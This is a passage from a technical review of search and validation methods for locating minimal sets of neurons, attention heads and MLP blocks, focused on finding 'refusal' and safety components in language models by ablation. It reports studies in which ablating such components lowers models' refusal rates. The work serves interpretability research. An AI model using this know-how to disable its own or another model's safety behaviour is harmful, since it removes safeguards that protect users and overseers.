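On 30 C programs, the method ran 80.5% fewer tests than Chisel alone. The reduced programs were the same size in 19 cases and slightly larger in three. Size improved by 6.7% on average, but nearly all of that came from six programs on which both versions ran out of time and the faster one had got further by then.

In one of the three larger results, skipping led to a final program 1.3% larger than Chisel's. While reducing a program that triggered a compiler bug, the method skipped four versions that would have passed. In three of them, deleting "if" statements let the compiler optimise the code more aggressively, which brought back the bug after it had disappeared from a longer version.

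The estimate can also be far too high. When ddmin runs on the eight-component model in the order A to H, three reduced sets pass: {A, B, C, D, E, F}, then {B, C, D, E, F}, then {B, C, D, E}. None of them is a subset of a failed set, so M reaches 3, although the test isn't monotone. If the search then reached {B, C}, it would skip it with 95% probability, because {A, B, C, D} had failed. M rises even after tests that could not have revealed a violation of monotonicity, and the method skips the tests that could. For refusal, it would be safer to run a fixed share of the skippable tests and base the estimate on those alone.

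### Removing bundles and swapping components

A search can also escape a dead end by changing more than one component at a time. Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues (2026), in *ApproxBrain*, describe a *hierarchical search* for the neurons that a simulated nervous system needs for a task. It starts with large groups, such as whole classes of cell, and works down to single neurons, keeping several candidate sets throughout. At each step it can remove one group, remove a random bundle of groups, or restore one group and remove another. If it kept only one candidate set and removed only one group at a time, it would be ordinary backward elimination.

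Bundles help when components can be removed safely only in combination, as with D and E in the eight-component model. Swaps help when an early choice has led to the wrong set. Suppose head A can produce a refusal alone, while heads B and C can do so only together, and the search has ended at {B, C}. Restoring A and removing B gives {A, C}, which is no smaller but still passes. The search can then remove C, leaving only A.

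Trying every such move is practical only for pairs within a small set. For a set of 15 heads in a model with 1,000, there are 105 pairs to remove and 14,775 possible swaps. At one minute per test, the pairs would take less than two hours and the swaps about ten days.

The size of the bundles matters too. On a simulated circuit of 2,488 neurons, Mahdavi and colleagues first used bundles of three neurons and a limit of 150 tests. The search removed only one neuron, however much damage they allowed. When they added bundles of between 1% and 50% of the neurons and raised the limit to 400 tests, the search removed up to 276. The first result was therefore due to the limit on tests rather than the circuit. Removing 276 neurons at random did about the same damage, so even the second search didn't identify special neurons.

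### Two searches on a simulated fly

The same researchers also describe *complement splitting*, which is closer to delta debugging:

1. Try to remove all the candidate neurons at once.
2. If the test fails, split them into parts and try to remove each part separately.
3. Remove all the parts that passed in step 2 together, and test again. If this fails, remove them one at a time, keeping any part whose removal now fails.
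4. Split each part that failed in step 2 and repeat.

If a part fails only when it contains a neuron necessary for the task, the number of parts to test grows roughly as k log n, where k is the number of necessary neurons and n is the number of candidates. Without that assumption, there is no such limit. Mahdavi and colleagues attribute the need for step 3 to their test not being monotone, since removing two neurons can destroy the task even if removing either one doesn't. But that is redundancy, which can happen on a monotone test. In 40 runs on small artificial systems, the combined removal failed in 14 of 75 cases. It failed about three quarters of the time in systems with interchangeable components, but never in systems where each component added its own part or where all the important ones were necessary. True non-monotonicity causes the opposite problem, because two parts that can be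 removed only together both fail in step 2, and the search may keep both if it never tests them together.

The main comparison used a published simulation of a fruit fly's nerve cord, in which stimulating one neuron makes the motor neurons produce a walking rhythm. The model has 4,604 neurons. The searches always kept the stimulated neuron and the 144 motor neurons, which left 4,459 candidates. Earlier researchers had found that three of these were enough, making a circuit of 148. Each search could use up to 400 tests, and complement splitting ran with seven random seeds:

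| Search | Tests used | Neurons left |
|---|---|---|
| complement splitting, five seeds | 66 to 97 | 148 |
| complement splitting, sixth seed | 152 | 319 |
| complement splitting, seventh seed | 89 | 4,046 |
| hierarchical search | 400 | 221 |

Three of the five successful runs recovered the published circuit exactly. The other two replaced one of its three neurons with a different one. During the search, the test allowed the rhythm score, which runs from 0 to 1, to fall by up to 0.35. In a stricter check with new values for the model's random parameters, the score fell by an average of 0.017 for the published circuit and 0.078 for the substitute. The substitute fails if the limit is 0.05 but passes if it is 0.10, so the number of alternative circuits depends on the limit.

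The hierarchical search kept the three necessary neurons but also 73 that made no difference. It ran out of tests, whereas the two unsuccessful runs of complement splitting stopped with most of their tests unused. Mahdavi and colleagues attribute those failures to the path the search took. A version that tested several parts in parallel reached 148 neurons with only one of four seeds.

Neither search was best everywhere. On artificial systems with ten components, ordinary backward elimination found the smallest set in all 21 cases, while the hierarchical search missed it in 11. On a model of the fly's whole central nervous system, with 176,422 neurons, the hierarchical search did much better than complement splitting. But it had 1,200 tests and complement splitting had 250, so this comparison doesn't show which method is better at that scale. With the limit on damage at 0.5, the hierarchical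 search kept only 93 of the 157,670 candidates. Complement splitting met the strictest limit only by removing nothing.

The walking circuit is an unusually favourable case for complement splitting, because only three of the 4,459 candidates matter. Searches for refusal neurons have found dozens per model, with signs of redundancy, so the method would probably need many more tests for refusal. With the same model and test, a single run could have reported 148 neurons or 4,046 depending on the seed, so researchers who apply such a search to refusal should use several seeds and publish the result of each.

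## How to check a reported set

When removing 60 neurons lowers a model's refusal rate, a researcher has to rule out several other explanations before calling them refusal neurons. For example, removing any 60 neurons might have done the same, or the effect might appear only on the prompts used in the search.

### Random sets of the same size

Removing anything from a model does some damage. Li and Subramani therefore compare each reported set with a control set. They draw the control at random from the remaining components, with the same number of heads and the same number of MLP blocks, and define

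necessity = (accuracy without the control set − accuracy without the reported set) / accuracy of the full model.

If a model scores 90%, and scores 70% without the control set and 25% without the reported set, the necessity is 45/90 = 0.5.

Llama 3.2 3B has 672 heads and 28 MLP blocks, so a control that ignored component type would consist almost entirely of heads. But matching the control to the set by type isn't always possible. On addition, this model's 70 highest-scoring components included all 28 MLP blocks, which left none for the control. A control made only of heads probably does less damage, which would make the necessity score too high.

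Control neurons should come from the same layers as the reported set, as they did in the study of ten vision-language models and in *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment*. If disabling the set does more damage than disabling its controls, the set matters, but it may still contain unnecessary components and may be just as important for other tasks.

### New prompts and other abilities

Held-out prompts from the collection used in the search can show whether the effect extends beyond the prompts searched, but they share those prompts' style and topics. Prompts from another source are a harder test, and one source may not be enough. Li, Zhang and colleagues tested Gemma 4 31B on prompts from two sources. Ablating the safety neurons lowered refusal by only 2 points on Do-Not-Answer, but by 26.7 points on the 472 requests that most of their models refused, averaged over versions with different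 images or no image. With only one of these collections, their conclusion about how much the neurons matter on new prompts could have depended on which one they chose.

Tests on harmless prompts and general ability can rule out damage to the whole model only if the model did well on them before ablation. Li, Zhang and colleagues tested five models on MMMU, a test with questions about images, and ablation changed the scores by at most 1.1 points. But the original scores were only 20% to 31% on a test that is mostly multiple choice, so the models had little accuracy to lose. Their results on the MMLU knowledge test are more informative because the original scores ranged from 51% to 86%.

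### Correcting for many tests

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which Li, Zhang and colleagues used to limit false positives, ranks components by *p-value*, the probability that an irrelevant component would show an effect at least as large. If m is the number of components tested, it accepts the top k, where k is the largest number for which the kth p-value is at most

5% × k/m.

With 500 tests, accepting 76 neurons requires a p-value of at most 0.76% for the last of them. Accepting only seven requires 0.07%.

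P-values this small are hard to establish. On average, only 0.2 of the study's 300 control neurons would pass a threshold of 0.07%, too few to show how common such large effects are. The researchers assumed that the controls' effects followed a normal distribution. If extreme effects are more common than this distribution predicts, false positives could make up more than 5% of the confirmed neurons. The correction also treats neurons one at a time, so it doesn't show whether the final set is minimal.

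### Rerunning the search

A search may return a different set if the researcher changes the order of the components, the sample of prompts, the random seed or the values that replace removed components. The *Jaccard index* measures how well two sets agree. It is the number of components in both sets divided by the number in at least one.

Suppose one run returns ten heads, another returns eight, and six heads are in both. Then 10 + 8 − 6 = 12 heads are in at least one set, and the Jaccard index is 6/12 = 0.5. Two random sets of these sizes from a model with 1,000 heads would share 0.08 heads on average. An index of 0.5 is therefore far above chance, even though four of the first ten heads are missing from the second set.

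The scoring method can affect which components are in the set more than the task does. Li and Subramani scored components with integrated gradients and with relevance patching (RelP), which replaces the gradient with a signal similar to layer-wise relevance propagation. For the same task, the two methods' sets of heads and MLP blocks had an average Jaccard index of 0.23, which means that sets of equal size would share about 37% of their members. For two different tasks scored with integrated gradients, the average was 0.56, or about 72% shared for sets of equal size.

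Chen, Parker and Arora (2026), in *LAWFUL*, built reruns into a greedy search. They studied a small transformer that predicts radar signals from recorded body movements and has 18 heads and MLP blocks. They measured how closely its predictions followed the law relating a radar signal's frequency to speed, then looked for a set that would preserve this agreement:

1. Add whichever component improves the agreement most, and repeat until the set reaches a target.
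2. Go through the newly added components in random order, removing any that the set can do without.
3. Do step 2 with eight different orders and keep the smallest result.
4. Raise the target and continue from that set.

The final set of nine components recovered 91% of the full model's score. Chen, Parker and Arora report only the smallest of their eight results, although they could have checked stability by comparing all eight, without running more searches. That check would have been easy to pass, because each round can remove only newly added components, and six of the final nine were already fixed when the last round began. Restarting the whole search with different first choices would be a better test.

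They also patched the same nine components with values from the wrong part of the recording, a control that random sets can't provide. The score fell by 3.05, compared with 0.09 with values from the right part, so the result depended on the information in those components and not just on their location.

A reliable search can return sets with low overlap, because a model with redundant components has several correct answers. The two smallest sets in the eight-component model, {A, C} and {B, C}, have an overlap index of only 1/3. When two runs disagree, the researcher can test both sets on new prompts. If both pass, they are probably real alternatives, but if either fails, the search may have fitted that set to the original prompts.

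### Important to the task, or to every task

To test whether the components found for a task are specific to it, Li and Subramani compared six tasks in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. Besides addition and two sets of science questions, the tasks were Boolean logic, the name task and finding an object's colour in a passage. For each task, they took the top 10% of components on each of 1,000 examples and kept those that appeared in at least half of these lists. They then removed each set and measured accuracy on 200 other examples. Their measure of specificity is

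specificity gap = fall in a task's accuracy without its own set − average fall without each of the other tasks' sets.

The table gives the averages over all models and tasks, with the gap in percentage points:

| Units and scoring method | Necessity, zero ablation | Necessity, mean ablation | Gap, zero ablation | Gap, mean ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| heads and MLP blocks, integrated gradients | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
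| heads and MLP blocks, RelP | 0.11 | 0.14 | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| neurons, integrated gradients | 0.49 | 0.49 | 29.4 | 36.1 |
| neurons, RelP | 0.50 | 0.45 | 26.8 | 30.7 |

The sets in the first row have the highest necessity but almost no specificity. In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 components belonged to all six sets: 14 MLP blocks and three heads. One of the heads attended mainly to the start-of-text marker, which is unrelated to any particular task.

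Li and Subramani also tested removing only the components in one task's set that weren't in another's. For addition, this reduced accuracy by 95% on addition and by 25% on the other tasks. For the other five tasks, it reduced accuracy on other tasks about as much as on the task itself, or more.

Li and Subramani got nearly the same results whether they replaced the missing outputs with zero or the mean. But they applied both kinds of ablation to the same sets, so this doesn't show that a search using a different ablation would find the same components. Zhou and colleagues' two kinds of ablation produced almost entirely different lists of safety heads.

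Sets of neurons were much more specific, but the few neurons that recur across examples may represent something trivial. Li and Subramani repeated the search in Gemma 2 2B with *features*, patterns of activity that a separate network learns to extract from the residual stream. Removing the 256 features that recurred across examples of the name task left accuracy at 100%. Removing each example's own top features instead made the correct name at least 160,000 times less likely. They conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name vary between examples. A search for neurons that matter on every harmful prompt could similarly find neurons that respond to the format of a request.

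A test of general ability shows whether removing refusal components damages other tasks. To measure specificity, a researcher also needs to remove sets found for other tasks and check whether this damages refusal as much as removing the refusal set does. Li and Subramani's tasks all have short answers and none involves refusal, so the size of the gap for refusal is unknown.

### Losing the decision or the usual wording

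An ablated model may stop saying "I cannot help with that" but still decline in other words. To detect this, Li, Zhang and colleagues divided the drop in refusals measured by a judge by the drop measured by keyword matching. A low ratio means the model mostly lost its stock phrases but kept declining, while a ratio near 1 suggests that it lost the decision to refuse as well.

On the 472 requests, without images, the ratio ranged from 0.09 to 1.88 across the ten models. It also depended on the prompts, as these four models show:

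| Model | Ratio on Do-Not-Answer | Ratio on the 472 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 0.59 | 0.85 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.09 | 0.97 |
| GLM-4.1V 9B Thinking | 0.47 | 1.88 |

For Gemma, keyword-rated refusal fell by 23.5 points on Do-Not-Answer but judge-rated refusal fell by 2, which gives the ratio of 0.09. On the other requests, the same neurons seem to affect the decision to refuse. The ratio can exceed 1 because keyword matching misses indirect refusals and therefore also misses their loss. A model may also keep a refusal phrase but go on to answer.

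Li, Zhang and colleagues say that the eight models with ratios of 0.37 or more on the 472 requests show an effect on the decision to refuse. This is generous for ratios near 0.37, where the judge found only 37 lost refusals for every 100 found by keyword matching. Their search also favoured neurons that control wording, because it relied on the first-token refusal score. Any paper whose search relies on that score should also report the judge's results.

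### Whether the set stays in place

A list of refusal components may be out of date after further training. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, tracked circuits in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B during fine-tuning on tasks unrelated to refusal. Their components were individual weight matrices, and their main measure was

circuit distance = sum over all connections of |effect after training − effect before|.

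The circuits changed on every task, even when the model already answered all the training examples correctly. Connections in attention usually changed more than those in MLP blocks. For continuing repeated patterns in Mistral, the distances were 1.65 for attention and 0.84 for MLP blocks, in the study's units. For recalling facts, they were 1.15 and 0.46. Choosing the right pronoun was an exception, with 0.89 for attention and 0.95 for MLP blocks.

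These distances are weak evidence that the circuits moved to different components. If every effect doubled, the distance would be large but the ranking of components would be unchanged. Some of the change is probably noise, because on arithmetic, rankings of the attention connections from two samples of the data had a correlation of only 0.45. The overlap between the sets found before and after training would be easier to interpret.

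A second experiment tested whether the original circuit helps in choosing which components to train. On arithmetic, training 800 components from the circuit worked no better than training 800 random ones with the same mix of attention and MLP matrices, though both worked better than training the whole model. Training the circuit's components beat training random ones by 2 points at making the model forget hazardous biology, and by 0.3 points at making it forget how to continue patterns.

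Chen, Chen and colleagues conclude that localization seems useful mainly because researchers test it on factual knowledge, which depends on the slower-changing MLP blocks. The 2-point advantage supports this only modestly. They got better results on arithmetic by selecting components from the circuit found after fine-tuning, but that requires fine-tuning the model first. Anyone relying on a list of refusal components should therefore repeat the search after each round of training.

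### Where a behaviour is and where to change it

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether the best place to change a behaviour is where a search locates it. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* reports their experiments on 652 factual statements that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, completes correctly. They located each fact by *causal tracing*, a form of denoising. They added noise to the subject of a sentence, such as "Paris" in "Paris is located in", restored the original outputs of a few neighbouring MLP layers, and measured how much the probability of the right answer recovered. They then edited the weights of one layer to make the model give a false answer.

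Hase and colleagues found that tracing didn't predict which edits would work. At layer 6, the usual choice for such edits, the correlation between the tracing effect and the success of the edit was −0.13. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. Average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so tracing had little variation to explain within most layers. But they found the same pattern with other editing methods, models and datasets.

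They also tried editing tasks closer to what tracing measures. Tracing was most informative when the edit had to make the model give the true answer despite the noise, but always editing the same early or middle layer still worked better than using tracing to choose the layer. They still consider tracing a reasonable way to locate information. An edit to one layer can override a fact stored in another, because later layers use whatever the edited layer adds to the residual stream.

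Successful edits are also poor evidence that a search found the right components. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, studied truthfulness in Alpaca 7B. They selected 16 of its 1,024 heads by how well the heads' activations distinguished true answers from false ones. Adding a fixed direction to the outputs of these heads improved the model's answers more than doing the same to random heads. But when they trained the best possible edit for each set, editing random heads often worked as well as editing the selected ones, and both came close to the result of training across all the heads. They then edited 24 random heads one at a time. Five worked just as well alone, and none of the five was good at distinguishing true answers from false ones.

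A comparison with random sets can therefore favour the reported set only because the intervention is better suited to it. The selected heads kept a slight advantage when the model was tested on choosing between fixed answers, so they may have more to do with the model's knowledge than with the text it generates. Wang and Veitch caution that even this advantage isn't rigorous evidence.

Their objection is less serious for sets found by ablation. A trained edit can add a behaviour at a location that had no part in it before, whereas ablation mainly removes what a component already contributed. Ablation can still mislead by feeding unusual values to later layers, so the result is more convincing if it holds for several replacement values.
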